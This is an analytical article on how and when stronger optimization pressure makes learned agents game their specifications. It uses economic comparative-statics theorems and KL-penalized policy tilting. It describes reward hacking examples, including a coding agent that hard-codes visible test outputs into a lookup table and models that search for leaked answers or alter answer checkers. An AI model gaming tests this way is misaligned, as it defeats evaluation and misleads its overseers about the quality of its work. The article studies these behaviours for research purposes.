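# When more optimization pressure predictably increases specification gaming in learned agents

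## What does it mean for gaming to rise with optimization pressure?

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated measure by means its designers did not intend. It is usually called reward hacking when the measure is a training reward or an automatic grader. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about sixty examples. In one, a robot arm was rewarded for the height of a red block's underside. The designers wanted the red block on top of a blue one, but the arm flipped the red block over instead. Many researchers expect gaming to get worse as optimization gets stronger. Economists have tools for studying whether, and under what conditions, an increase in one quantity must increase another.

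Coding agents, language models that write, run and revise programs with little supervision, are a clear example. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked these agents to build thirty pieces of systems software from written specifications. The agents could run visible tests, each of which exercised one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would, without adding any requirement beyond the specification.

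One task was to write a compiler for the programming language C. In a single run, OpenAI's agent Codex produced both an honest attempt of 7,900 lines and a 2,900-line lookup table. The honest attempt passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. To make the lookup table, Codex had put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs, so the table only had to recognise each test program and print the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE, the search program that managed the run, selected the lookup table because it ranks candidates by their visible score.

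Here the visible pass rate is the proxy score (P), the quantity that selection or training raises. The designers want a working compiler, so the true value (U) is how well the compiler works. The hidden pass rate is an imperfect measure of U, because a finite set of tests cannot prove that a compiler is correct. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming when developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. The lookup table meets both conditions, neither of which depends on what the agent was trying to do.

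### Four quantities that can come apart

People who say that gaming has increased may mean that the proxy score has risen. They may instead mean that the rate of gaming (the fraction of tasks or outputs in which the agent exploits the measure) has risen, or that the agent spends a larger share of its effort on exploits. Or they may mean that true value, U, is lower than it was under less pressure.

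A small calculation with the compiler shows the difference between them. Suppose a model writes the honest compiler 98 times in 100 and the lookup table twice. The 2% is an assumption, but Zhao and colleagues measured the scores. We draw n programs from the model and keep the one with the highest visible score (best-of-n). Since the lookup table outscores the honest compiler, it is kept whenever it appears at least once among the n programs, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

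| Programs drawn (n) | Average proxy score | Rate of gaming | Share of effort on gaming | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 2% | 0.7% | 42% |
| 10 | 61% | 18% | 0.7% | 35% |
| 50 | 81% | 64% | 0.7% | 16% |
| 100 | 91% | 87% | 0.7% | 6% |

The proxy score and the rate of gaming rise together while true value collapses. A fall in true value while the proxy score keeps rising is called overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used the term for language models optimized against a learned judge of quality. The effort column stays constant because the model is the same at every n. If effort is measured in lines of code, lookup tables take up 0.7% of it whether one draws a single program or a hundred. Anyone who measured only effort would miss the resulting program's change from almost always honest to mostly gamed.

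Effort can also fall as gaming spreads, because an exploit often takes less work than the intended task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses this to detect gaming. It cuts a model's written reasoning short at various points and checks how early the reasoning is enough to earn the reward. A model that needs very little of its reasoning is suspected of gaming. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) focus instead on how effort is divided. Their agent splits a fixed budget among many aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluator scores. It neglects the unscored aspects, though it may never write anything as blatant as a lookup table.

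A program can have a low true value without containing an exploit. On a database task in SpecBench, agents wrote a separate handler for each command, and the handlers could not pass information to one another when a query combined them. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate gaming. They inspected the generated programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits were rare, while failures to make features work together were much more common. Even the honest compiler has a gap of ten points between its two scores. A gap between P and U at one level of pressure also does not show that U fell as pressure grew, since the database program may never have been any better.

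Gaming and true value can rise together. For example, an agent might game 5 of 100 tasks and honestly solve 40, then game 10 and honestly solve 85 after more training. Its rate of gaming per task has doubled, and true value has slightly more than doubled. But the gamed share of passing solutions has fallen from 11.1% to 10.5%, so two researchers using different denominators would report opposite trends for the same agent.

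Published rates differ in this way. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the file that checks the answer, which the models could alter. An attempt counts as gaming if it passes the check but the arithmetic is wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) rewrote tests to contradict the specification, so any pass is a cheat and the denominator contains no task that an honest agent could pass. Letting models resubmit after feedback raised both their average pass rate on ordinary tasks, from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on the impossible ones, from 33% to 38%.

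It also matters whether one counts attempts or successes. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested frontier coding models in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for it in the project's history or elsewhere on the disk, mostly on the hardest problems. A failed search earns no score, so it falls outside the two-part definition of gaming, but it is good evidence of what the model would do in an environment where the answer could leak.

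### What counts as pressure

Optimization pressure, written β, is how strongly an agent is pushed towards a higher proxy score relative to whatever constrains its behaviour. Researchers use "pressure" for at least six different changes, which do not all alter the same part of the agent's problem.

Best-of-n enlarges the pool of candidates that the selector picks from, without changing the model. Only the candidates' ranking matters, so doubling every score would not change which one is selected. The selector cannot pick an exploit that the model never generates.

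Training with a KL penalty works differently. KL divergence measures how far a trained or selected policy π has moved from its starting policy π₀, a policy being the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses what to do. It is the average, over the outputs of π, of log(π/π₀), and it is zero when the two policies agree. The training objective is then

average proxy score − (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀).

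A weaker penalty means a larger β, so each unit of proxy score moves the agent further from where it started. Many papers, including Wang, Tian and colleagues' survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), use β for the weight of the penalty itself, so a higher β there means less pressure.

More training steps move the policy further along a possibly indirect path towards the optimum, without changing the objective. Gao and colleagues found that in their experiments a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, because true value depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. Extra rounds of search by a program such as AIDE similarly give the agent more chances to find a high-scoring candidate, whether it does the task as intended or games the specification.

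More reasoning before an answer lets an agent discover more within one attempt, but it is unclear whether this should increase gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that time to think might lead models to reconsider if they exploit loopholes on impulse, but should increase gaming if they exploit them by working out how the scoring works.

A larger reward makes passing more worthwhile relative to drawbacks such as effort or the risk of detection. Under the KL-penalized objective, doubling every reward is the same as doubling β. If there are no drawbacks to weigh against the reward, multiplying it doesn't change which option is best. If the punishment for cheating grows in proportion to the reward, the balance between them may not change either.

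Greater capability is harder to classify as optimization pressure than the other items on the list, because it changes which options the agent has, both honest and dishonest, and how difficult each one is. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm might find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. Yet Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores in stronger models, and Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. Capability strengthens the push towards a high score but also makes honest work a better way of getting one, so treating it as just another form of pressure assumes an answer to whether it increases gaming.

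Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare optimization pressure across methods, so it is not a suitable common scale for all six changes. They found that reinforcement learning, which updates the model itself from its scores, produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n when no two outputs tie, and at most that when some do. In the compiler example, where all the honest programs tie, the divergence is about 0.26 at n = 10 and 3.0 at n = 100, compared with 1.4 and 3.6 from the formula.

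*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a counterexample small enough to check by hand. Three outputs are equally likely at the start and all are worthless, but the proxy gives one of them a point. Shifting probability towards a different output can reduce the average error even at a divergence of 0.280 from the starting distribution, while shifting it towards the overrated output increases the error at a divergence of only 0.013. Divergence is therefore a usable measure of optimization pressure within one method, but a poor way to compare methods.

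### From Goodhart's law to claims about direction

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a definition. A proxy is hackable if one policy can have a higher proxy score than another but a lower true value. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the proxy rewards only a clean attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, so the proxy is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen.

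Such harmless omissions can become harmful when the agent has more policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can choose among all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as true value does, or if one of the two measures is constant and ranks nothing. Almost every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable. The visible compiler tests are an example, as the lookup table and the honest compiler show.

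The result shows whether a bad pair of policies exists, but not whether an optimizer moves from the better policy to the worse one, or whether it moves further under more optimization pressure. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". One remedy they propose, limiting optimization, assumes that less pressure brings less gaming.

Comparative statics, a part of economics, addresses such claims by comparing the best choice before and after one condition changes, with everything else fixed. For instance, a monopolist's output falls when each unit costs more to make. Monotone comparative statics, which rests on theorems by Topkis and by Milgrom and Shannon, gives the direction of the change without assuming smooth curves or a single best option. This suits gaming fairly well, because an agent that switches between a compiler and a lookup table makes a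 jump rather than a small adjustment.

A claim about direction is weaker than a fitted curve because it gives no amounts. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas that predict how much true value to expect at a given KL divergence. But the coefficients depend on the size of the judge and its training data, and best-of-n needs a different formula from reinforcement learning. The figures in the compiler table also depend on the assumption that 2% of candidates are lookup tables. Changing that share to 0.1% would change nearly every figure, but 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ would still increase with n for any share g between zero and one. We can therefore predict the direction without knowing g, because it depends only on how the candidates rank.

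"Monotone" means that the quantity never falls as optimization pressure increases over the range in question, though it may stay flat or jump suddenly upward. For an ideal optimizer, the proxy score is guaranteed to be monotone, but the rate of gaming is not. Wahi notes that the best attainable proxy score cannot fall when the permitted distance from the start grows, because every policy that was available before is still available.

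Gaming can also become less common as optimization pressure increases. Suppose that 1% of the model's programs are excellent compilers that pass 99% of the visible tests, 2% are lookup tables as before, and the rest are mediocre compilers. Under best-of-n, the rate of gaming rises from 2% at n = 1 to 39% at n = 50, then falls to 32% at n = 100 and to below 1% at n = 500, while the proxy score keeps rising. The rate falls because a larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent compiler, which passes more of the visible tests than a lookup table does.

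## When must an agent that picks its best option game more under more pressure?

The easiest agent to analyse knows all of its options and always picks the best one. Suppose that each option x has a proxy score P(x) and a cost C(x), and that the agent maximizes

βP(x) − C(x).

The cost can stand for effort, the risk of detection, or a reluctance to cheat left over from earlier training. A higher β means the agent accepts more cost for each extra point of score. Trained language models differ from this agent, notably in choosing their outputs partly at random, but the ideal case separates the effect of pressure from the effects of imperfect search.

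### The proxy score cannot fall

Let the agent pick x₁ when the pressure is β₁, and x₂ when the pressure is β₂, which is higher. Each choice is the best one at its own pressure, so

β₁P(x₁) − C(x₁) ≥ β₁P(x₂) − C(x₂)

β₂P(x₂) − C(x₂) ≥ β₂P(x₁) − C(x₁).

Now add the two inequalities. Both costs appear on both sides and cancel, and the rest rearranges to

(β₂ − β₁)(P(x₂) − P(x₁)) ≥ 0.

Since β₂ is larger than β₁, P(x₂) cannot be smaller than P(x₁). The proof holds for any kind of option, including numbers, programs and whole strategies, and for any P and C. If several options tie for best, it holds whichever one the agent picks. If β₁ is not negative, the cost of the chosen option cannot fall either, because the first inequality implies that C(x₂) − C(x₁) is at least β₁(P(x₂) − P(x₁)), which is zero or more.

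Economists use the same result for firms. Sarver (2023) points out in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes* that a firm that takes prices as given never produces less when the price of its product rises, whatever its technology. The price corresponds to β and the output to the proxy score.

The result also applies to some agents that face a hard limit instead of a cost. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* shows that, for arbitrary functions over any set of options, any solution found by putting a price on the limited resource also solves the problem with the limit. So the option our agent picks at a positive β has the highest proxy score of all options that cost no more than it does. For some limits, though, no price leads to the solution.

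The inequality for the proxy score holds whether a compiler's visible pass rate rises because the agent wrote a better compiler or because it stored more of the answers, so it does not show that gaming increases. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies theories from criminology to reward hacking, states that reward hacking "grows as optimization pushes harder against an imperfect proxy". For an agent that picks its best option, whether that is true depends on how gaming and honest work affect each other.

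### Ranking choices that have two parts

Let each option be a pair (h, w), where h is the amount of gaming and w is the amount of honest work. One option is higher than another if it has at least as much of both and more of at least one. Many options can't be ranked against each other this way. For example, (3, 1) has more gaming than (1, 3) but less honest work.

The theory defines two more options from each such pair. The join takes the larger amount of each activity, here (3, 3), and the meet takes the smaller amount of each, here (1, 1). A set of options is a lattice if it contains the join and the meet of any two of its members. If the agent can choose h and w separately, each from its own range, its options form a lattice. Under a fixed effort budget, like the one in Wang and Huang's model, they do not, because an agent with four hours can choose (3, 1) or (1, 3) but not (3, 3).

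An agent may also have several best options at once, so a rise in "the best choice" needs a definition. The usual one is the strong set order. A set B is higher than a set A if, for any member of A and any member of B, their join (for numbers, the larger of the two) belongs to B and their meet (the smaller) belongs to A. The two sets may overlap. For example, {2, 3, 4} is higher than {1, 2, 3}. But {2, 4} is not higher than {1, 3}, because the larger of 3 and 2 is missing from {2, 4}. When each set has only one member, the strong set order is the ordinary order. When each set has a largest and a smallest member, neither the largest nor the smallest falls when the set rises.

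Two conditions on the agent's payoff, f = βP − C, then matter. Increasing differences means that the gain from moving to a higher option does not shrink as the pressure rises. For any x′ higher than x, and any β₂ above β₁,

f(x′, β₂) − f(x, β₂) ≥ f(x′, β₁) − f(x, β₁).

For our agent, the costs cancel again, leaving the condition (β₂ − β₁)(P(x′) − P(x)) ≥ 0. Increasing differences therefore holds exactly when neither more gaming nor more honest work ever lowers the proxy score. Many proxies nearly meet this condition, but a grader that punishes obvious cheating would not.

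The other condition is supermodularity, and it concerns the two activities rather than the pressure. The payoff is supermodular if, for any two options, the payoffs of their join and meet add up to at least as much as the payoffs of the options themselves. With (3, 1) and (1, 3), this can be written as

f(3, 3) − f(1, 3) ≥ f(3, 1) − f(1, 1).

The left side is the gain from raising gaming from 1 to 3 when honest work is at 3, and the right side is the gain from the same increase when honest work is at 1. Under supermodularity, more honest work never makes gaming less worthwhile. The two activities are either complements, each making the other more worthwhile, or independent. For smooth payoffs, this means the cross-derivative ∂²f/∂h∂w is never negative.

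### Topkis's theorem

*Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* (Topkis, 1978) gives general conditions under which the solution of an optimization problem rises with a parameter. For our agent, the set of best options rises with β in the strong set order if the options form a lattice and the payoff is supermodular in (h, w) and has increasing differences between (h, w) and β.

The proof takes four steps, which Sarver sets out in a chain. Let x be a best option at the low pressure β₁ and x′ a best option at the high pressure β₂. Write x ∧ x′ for their meet and x ∨ x′ for their join. Then

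0 ≤ f(x, β₁) − f(x ∧ x′, β₁)

≤ f(x ∨ x′, β₁) − f(x′, β₁)

≤ f(x ∨ x′, β₂) − f(x′, β₂)

≤ 0.

The first line holds because x is a best option at β₁, so the meet cannot be better than x. The second line follows from supermodularity and the third from increasing differences. The last line holds because x′ is a best option at β₂, so the join cannot be better than x′. Since the chain starts and ends at zero, every term in it equals zero. The meet is therefore also a best option at β₁, and the join is also a best option at β₂, as the strong set order requires. If there is only one best option at each pressure, the join of x and x′ must be x′, so x′ has at least as much gaming and at least as much honest work as x.

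The usual calculus method gives a similar answer, but unlike Topkis's theorem, it requires a smooth, concave payoff and a best option away from the edges of the range.

If the agent chooses only how much to game, supermodularity holds trivially, and gaming rises with pressure however hard it is, as long as more gaming never lowers the score. If the agent also chooses how much honest work to do, gaming must still rise when the two activities are independent or complements. Suppose a chatbot earns points for flattering the user and separate points for correct facts, and neither makes the other harder. More pressure then brings more of both. If flattery earns extra points when the facts are right, the two activities are complements, and both still rise.

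Under Topkis's conditions, an agent under more pressure does at least as much honest work and gaming as it did before, so it never replaces one with the other.

### How much of this is necessary?

In *Monotone Comparative Statics*, Milgrom and Shannon (1994) replaced Topkis's conditions with weaker ones and showed in what sense no weaker conditions would suffice. The new conditions depend only on how the options rank at each pressure, not on the sizes of the gains.

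Single crossing replaces increasing differences. If a higher option is at least as good as a lower one at some pressure, it must remain at least as good at every higher pressure, and if it is strictly better, it must remain strictly better, though the gain may shrink. Quasisupermodularity replaces supermodularity and applies the same idea to the two activities. If the agent gains from gaming more when it does little honest work, it must also gain from gaming more when it does a lot.

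These weaker conditions help when the payoff is a product. If an agent keeps its score only when nobody detects the gaming, its expected reward is the score times the chance of escaping detection. Such a payoff can violate increasing differences even when its logarithm satisfies them. Taking logarithms does not change which option is best, so single crossing holds and the conclusion still holds.

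Milgrom and Shannon proved that the set of best options rises with both the parameter and the set of available options, whatever that set is, if and only if the payoff is quasisupermodular and satisfies single crossing. The proof that these conditions are sufficient follows Topkis's, but uses rankings instead of differences.

Single crossing must hold for every pair of options to guarantee that gaming never falls as pressure rises, whatever set of options the agent has. Suppose it fails for one pair, so that the agent prefers a blatant exploit to a mild one at low pressure but prefers the mild one at high pressure. If these are the only two options, the agent switches to the mild exploit as pressure rises, and gaming falls.

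For a particular set of options, gaming can rise with pressure even when single crossing fails, because the pair of options that violates it may never include the agent's best option and so may not affect behaviour. A developer who finds that the conditions fail can therefore no longer guarantee that gaming will rise, but has not shown that it will fall.

In one sense, the stronger condition, increasing differences, is also necessary. Suppose developers subtract a penalty p for each unit of gaming, and nobody knows in advance how large p will be. Sarver proves that for a one-dimensional choice, the best choice rises with the parameter for every p and every set of options only if the payoff without the penalty has increasing differences. Single crossing is not enough, because it allows the gain from more gaming to shrink as the parameter rises, and a penalty of the right size can turn the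 smaller gain into a loss.

*Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order* (Quah and Strulovici, 2009) relaxes single crossing. Its interval dominance order compares a higher option with a lower one only if, at the low pressure, the higher option is at least as good as everything between them. This guarantees a rising choice whenever the options form an interval, meaning a set with no gaps.

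For example, suppose an agent has three options. Not gaming gets a proxy score of 6 and takes 8 units of effort. Moderate gaming gets a score of 10 for the same effort. Blatant gaming takes only 5 units of effort but gets a score of 4, because the grader often detects it.

| Gaming | Payoff at β = 1 | Payoff at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 4 |
| Moderate | 2 | 12 |
| Blatant | −1 | 3 |

Single crossing fails because blatant gaming beats no gaming at β = 1 but loses to it at β = 2. The interval dominance order does not apply to that comparison, since moderate gaming lies between the two and beats both. The agent games moderately at either pressure, so gaming does not fall. But if the developers patch the moderate exploit, they leave a gap between the remaining options, and the agent then games blatantly at β = 1 and not at all at β = 2. Quah and Strulovici stress that single crossing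 is necessary only if the conclusion must hold under changes of this kind to the available options.

### When gaming displaces honest work

People who worry about specification gaming usually imagine an agent that cheats instead of working. An agent that spends its time copying test outputs has less time to write a compiler, and once it has the outputs, a better compiler adds little to its visible score. Cheating and working are then substitutes, so supermodularity fails, and the theorems of Topkis and of Milgrom and Shannon no longer determine whether gaming rises or falls with pressure.

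The following payoff is simple enough to solve exactly:

β(ah + cw) − ½(h − h₀)² − ½w² − khw,

where neither h nor w can be negative. Each unit of gaming earns a points and each unit of honest work earns c points. Without any pressure the agent would game by an amount h₀, and moving away from that amount becomes steadily more costly. The term khw makes the activities substitutes when k is positive, because doing more of one raises the cost of the other. The value of k must be less than one for the payoff to have a single peak.

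At an optimum where both activities are positive, a small change in either one has no effect on the payoff. This gives two equations:

h = h₀ + βa − kw

w = βc − kh.

Substituting the equation for w into the equation for h gives

h = [h₀ + β(a − kc)]/(1 − k²).

Gaming therefore rises with pressure only if a exceeds kc. That is, gaming must earn more than k times what honest work earns, where k measures how strongly the two activities interfere with each other.

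The table uses k = 0.5, c = 4 and h₀ = 0.3, which puts the dividing line at a = 2. An exploit earns too little to survive when a = 1, but enough when a = 3.

| β | Gaming, a = 1 | Honest work, a = 1 | Proxy score, a = 1 | Gaming, a = 3 | Honest work, a = 3 | Proxy score, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 3.07 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 3.87 |
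| 0.3 | 0 | 1.20 | 4.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5.60 |

The proxy score rises in both cases, as the adding-up proof requires, but gaming disappears in the first and grows by half in the second. An observer who saw only the proxy scores could not tell whether gaming was growing or disappearing. In the second case, gaming still falls from 80% to 50% of the agent's total activity, because honest work grows faster.

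Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”*, explain the Milgrom and Shannon theorem in terms of a direct and an indirect effect, and the same distinction explains the table. Pressure directly makes gaming more worthwhile, by a for each unit of β. It also encourages honest work, by c for each unit of β, which in turn makes gaming less worthwhile, by kc. This indirect effect reinforces the direct one if gaming and honest work are complements, but works against it and can outweigh it if they are substitutes.

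The two effects can also occur at different times. For the agent with a = 1, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 increases gaming from 0.27 to 0.37 if honest work stays fixed. Once honest work has adjusted too, gaming ends at 0.13. Sarver illustrates a similar case with two managers of one firm, each of whom responds to the other's previous decision. If gaming and honest work adjust in this way, gaming goes to 0.37, then 0.17, 0.19 and 0.14 on its way to 0.13. An experiment that stopped early, or that prevented the agent from improving its honest work, would therefore record an increase in gaming even though gaming decreases once both have fully adjusted.

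Gaming can also rise and then fall within a single case as pressure increases. At β = 0, the agent with a = 1 does no honest work and games by 0.3. Until β reaches about 0.043, honest work is not worthwhile and so does not compete with gaming, which rises to 0.34. Gaming then falls to zero at β = 0.3 and stays there. A study that covered only the lowest pressures would find gaming increasing and might wrongly predict that it would keep increasing.

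### The general condition

The comparison of a with kc is a special case of a condition that does not require quadratic costs. We can split the agent's decision into two steps. For each amount of gaming h, the agent first finds the amount of honest work that gives the highest payoff, which we call V(h, β). It then chooses the h that maximizes V(h, β).

For a fixed h, V rises with β at a rate equal to the proxy score of the option the agent would choose at that h. The change in honest work can be ignored because honest work was already at its best level. V therefore has increasing differences in h and β if the proxy score rises with h after honest work has adjusted. Only h is left to choose, so Topkis's theorem applies without any condition on how gaming and honest work interact.

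So gaming must rise with pressure if an extra unit of gaming adds more to the proxy score than the honest work it displaces would have added. In the quadratic example, the best honest work for a given h is βc − kh, so the proxy score is (a − kc)h + βc², which rises with h exactly when a exceeds kc. By Sarver's result about unknown penalties, the general condition is also necessary for gaming to rise under every possible penalty per unit of gaming and every set of available amounts of gaming.

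This requirement is weaker than supermodularity because it concerns gaming alone. Topkis's theorem guarantees that gaming and honest work both rise, but someone worried about gaming needs only the first guarantee. *Generalized Monotonicity Analysis* (Strulovici and Weber, 2010) develops a broader method for such problems, which can track a subset of the variables, or some function of them, rather than the whole choice.

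The condition is easiest to meet when honest work earns nothing, because gaming then displaces no honest score. ImpossibleBench comes close to this case, since its tasks can be passed only by cheating. In the quadratic example, c would be near zero, and any positive a would make gaming rise. Honest work does earn points on ordinary tasks, so a rise in cheating on impossible tasks does not imply a rise on possible ones.

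The score, as well as the costs, can make gaming and honest work substitutes. Suppose a lookup table passes a fraction h of the tests and honest code independently passes a fraction w. The overall pass rate is h + w − hw, because a test that both would pass counts only once. The −hw term makes the two substitutes, and since β multiplies the whole score, the substitution becomes stronger as pressure rises. Enough pressure would make them substitutes even if the costs made them complements.

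A weaker guarantee still holds in such cases. Amir and Rietzke show that comparing only two situations requires weaker assumptions than making a claim about a whole range. Suppose the costs alone do not make the activities substitutes, and neither activity ever lowers the score. Their theorem then implies that an agent games at least as much under any positive pressure as under none, however the activities interact in the score. It does not establish whether gaming increases from one positive pressure to a higher one.

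For instance, suppose the score is h + 4w − hw, where w has a maximum of 1, meaning the job is finished, and the costs are those of the quadratic example with h₀ = 0.3 and k = 0. Gaming is 0.30 at β = 0, 0.36 at β = 0.1, 0.35 at β = 0.2 and 0.30 at β = 0.3. It rises and then falls back to its starting level, but never below it. It falls back because the agent finishes the job by β = 0.3, and gaming can add nothing to the score of a finished job.

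### Exploits that are all or nothing

An agent can't always game a little more or a little less. There was no natural halfway point between Codex's lookup table, with its visible pass rate of 97%, and the honest compiler, with 53%. Suppose that an agent has only these two options and that the lookup table costs F more than the honest attempt, perhaps because training has made the agent reluctant to cheat. It uses the lookup table when

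0.44β > F.

If F is 0.22, the two options are equally good for the agent at a threshold of β = 0.5. The agent never cheats at β = 0.49 and always cheats at β = 0.51, so its proxy score jumps from 53% to 97%. If the lookup table carries the smaller total penalty, as it may for an agent that cares only about effort, F is negative and the agent cheats at every level of pressure.

The jump is still monotone, and Topkis's theorem covers it without adjustment. Sarver uses the theorem in the same way for a firm with a fixed cost that it pays only if it operates, which makes its cost function discontinuous. A method based on derivatives would work poorly here, because the derivative of gaming with respect to pressure is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist.

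Some exploits take a fixed amount of effort to set up and can then be used to varying degrees. An agent might have to find out where the tests are stored before it can copy any of them. Suppose that gaming by any positive amount h earns h points and takes 0.08 + ½h² units of effort. If the agent games at all, its best amount is h = β, which gives it a net gain of ½β² − 0.08. This is positive only when β is above 0.4, so gaming is zero up to that point, then jumps to 0.4 and rises smoothly.

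Thresholds limit what developers can conclude from a clean test. An agent that never games at β = 0.3 may start at 0.4 or may never game at all, and its behaviour at 0.3 would be the same either way. A smooth curve can also mislead. If each of several hundred tasks has its own threshold, the rate of gaming at a given pressure is the fraction of tasks whose thresholds lie below it. That fraction rises in steps small enough to look smooth, even though the agent switches to gaming all at once on any single task.

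A fixed cost leads to a single threshold only if the exploit's advantage does not shrink as pressure rises. In the compiler example the honest attempt had the same score at every pressure, but an agent under more pressure might also write a better compiler. Suppose w units of honest work earn w points and cost ½w². The agent then chooses w = β, for a payoff of ½β². The exploit replaces the honest work, earns one point and costs 0.32, so its payoff is β − 0.32. This is higher only when β is between 0.4 and 1.6. As β rises, the proxy score jumps from 0.4 to 1 when the agent starts using the exploit and from 1 to 1.6 when it stops.

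The agent returns to honest work only if honest work can score higher than the exploit. Suppose honest work can earn at most one point, just as a test suite cannot award more than 100%. At high pressure, the finished honest job and the exploit then have the same score, but the honest job takes more effort (0.5 compared with 0.32). The agent starts to cheat at β = 0.4 and never stops. If the exploit earns 0.97 instead, like the lookup table, the agent goes back to honest work to gain the last 3%, but only once β is above 6.

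## Does the same hold for a trained policy that chooses at random?

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. More optimization pressure makes some answers more probable and others less so, rather than switching the model from one option to another. For training with a KL penalty, there is an exact formula for the change in probabilities.

Part of the earlier analysis still applies if we treat each whole policy as one option, with its average score as the proxy score and its KL divergence from the starting policy as the penalty. The adding-up proof then shows that neither the average proxy score nor the divergence falls as β rises, but it does not show whether gaming rises. Probabilities add up to one, so gaming can become more common only if honest work or plain failure becomes less common.

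### The tilted policy

The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective multiplies the starting probability of each output x by exp(βP(x)):

π_β(x) = π₀(x) exp(βP(x)) / Z(β).

Here Z(β) is the sum of π₀(x) exp(βP(x)) over all outputs, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives βP(x) = log(π_β(x)/π₀(x)) + log Z(β). If we substitute this for the score in the objective, π₀ cancels, and for any policy π we get

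average proxy score − (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀) = (1/β) × [log Z(β) − KL(π‖π_β)].

The term log Z(β) is the same for every π, and KL(π‖π_β) is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_β. The tilted policy π_β is therefore the only optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that researchers in control theory and language-model training each rediscovered it.

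*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a political question. The starting model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the neutral answer scores one point higher. At β = 1, tilting raises the neutral answer's probability only to 23%, because the result still depends heavily on the starting model's probabilities.

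Tilting multiplies the odds of one output over another by exp(β × the difference in their scores). An advantage of 0.2 points multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 5 and by 55 at β = 20. An output with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, but among the rest, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring outputs as β grows without limit, however rare they were at the start.

### The above-average rule

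To find out how fast a behaviour spreads, we can differentiate the logarithm of the tilted policy with respect to β. The derivative of log Z(β) is the policy's current average score, which we write as P̄, so

dπ_β(x)/dβ = π_β(x) × (P(x) − P̄).

Now let f be any quantity that varies between outputs, such as their length. Multiplying both sides by f(x) and adding up over all outputs gives

d(average of f)/dβ = Cov(f, P),

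where Cov is the covariance under the current policy. It is positive when outputs with a high f tend to have high scores. If f is the proxy score itself, the covariance is a variance, which confirms that the average score cannot fall.

For gaming, let f equal one for gamed outputs and zero for all others. The average of f is then the rate of gaming, and the identity becomes

d(rate of gaming)/dβ = rate of gaming × (average score of gamed outputs − P̄).

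Any other behaviour also becomes more likely exactly when it scores above the policy's current average. That average keeps rising, so a behaviour that becomes more likely at first may become less likely later.

Suppose a model fails 60% of the time for a score of 0, does honest work 39% of the time for 0.8, and games 1% of the time for 1.

| β | Fail | Honest | Game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
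| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 3% | 91% | 6% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0% | 84% | 16% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0% | 42% | 58% | 0.92 |
| 30 | 0% | 9% | 91% | 0.98 |

Gaming has the highest score, so it is always above average and becomes more common as β increases. Up to β = 5, the model still seems to be improving as intended, because honest work replaces most of the failures. Honest work peaks at about β = 5.5, when the average score reaches 0.8. After that, gaming grows mostly by replacing honest work, and it becomes more common than honest work at about β = 18.

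In a second example, honest work scores higher than the exploit but is less common. The model fails 60% of the time, scoring 0, does honest work 10% of the time, scoring 1, and uses the exploit 30% of the time, scoring 0.8.

| β | Fail | Honest | Game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 21% | 26% | 53% | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0% | 71% | 29% | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 0.99 |

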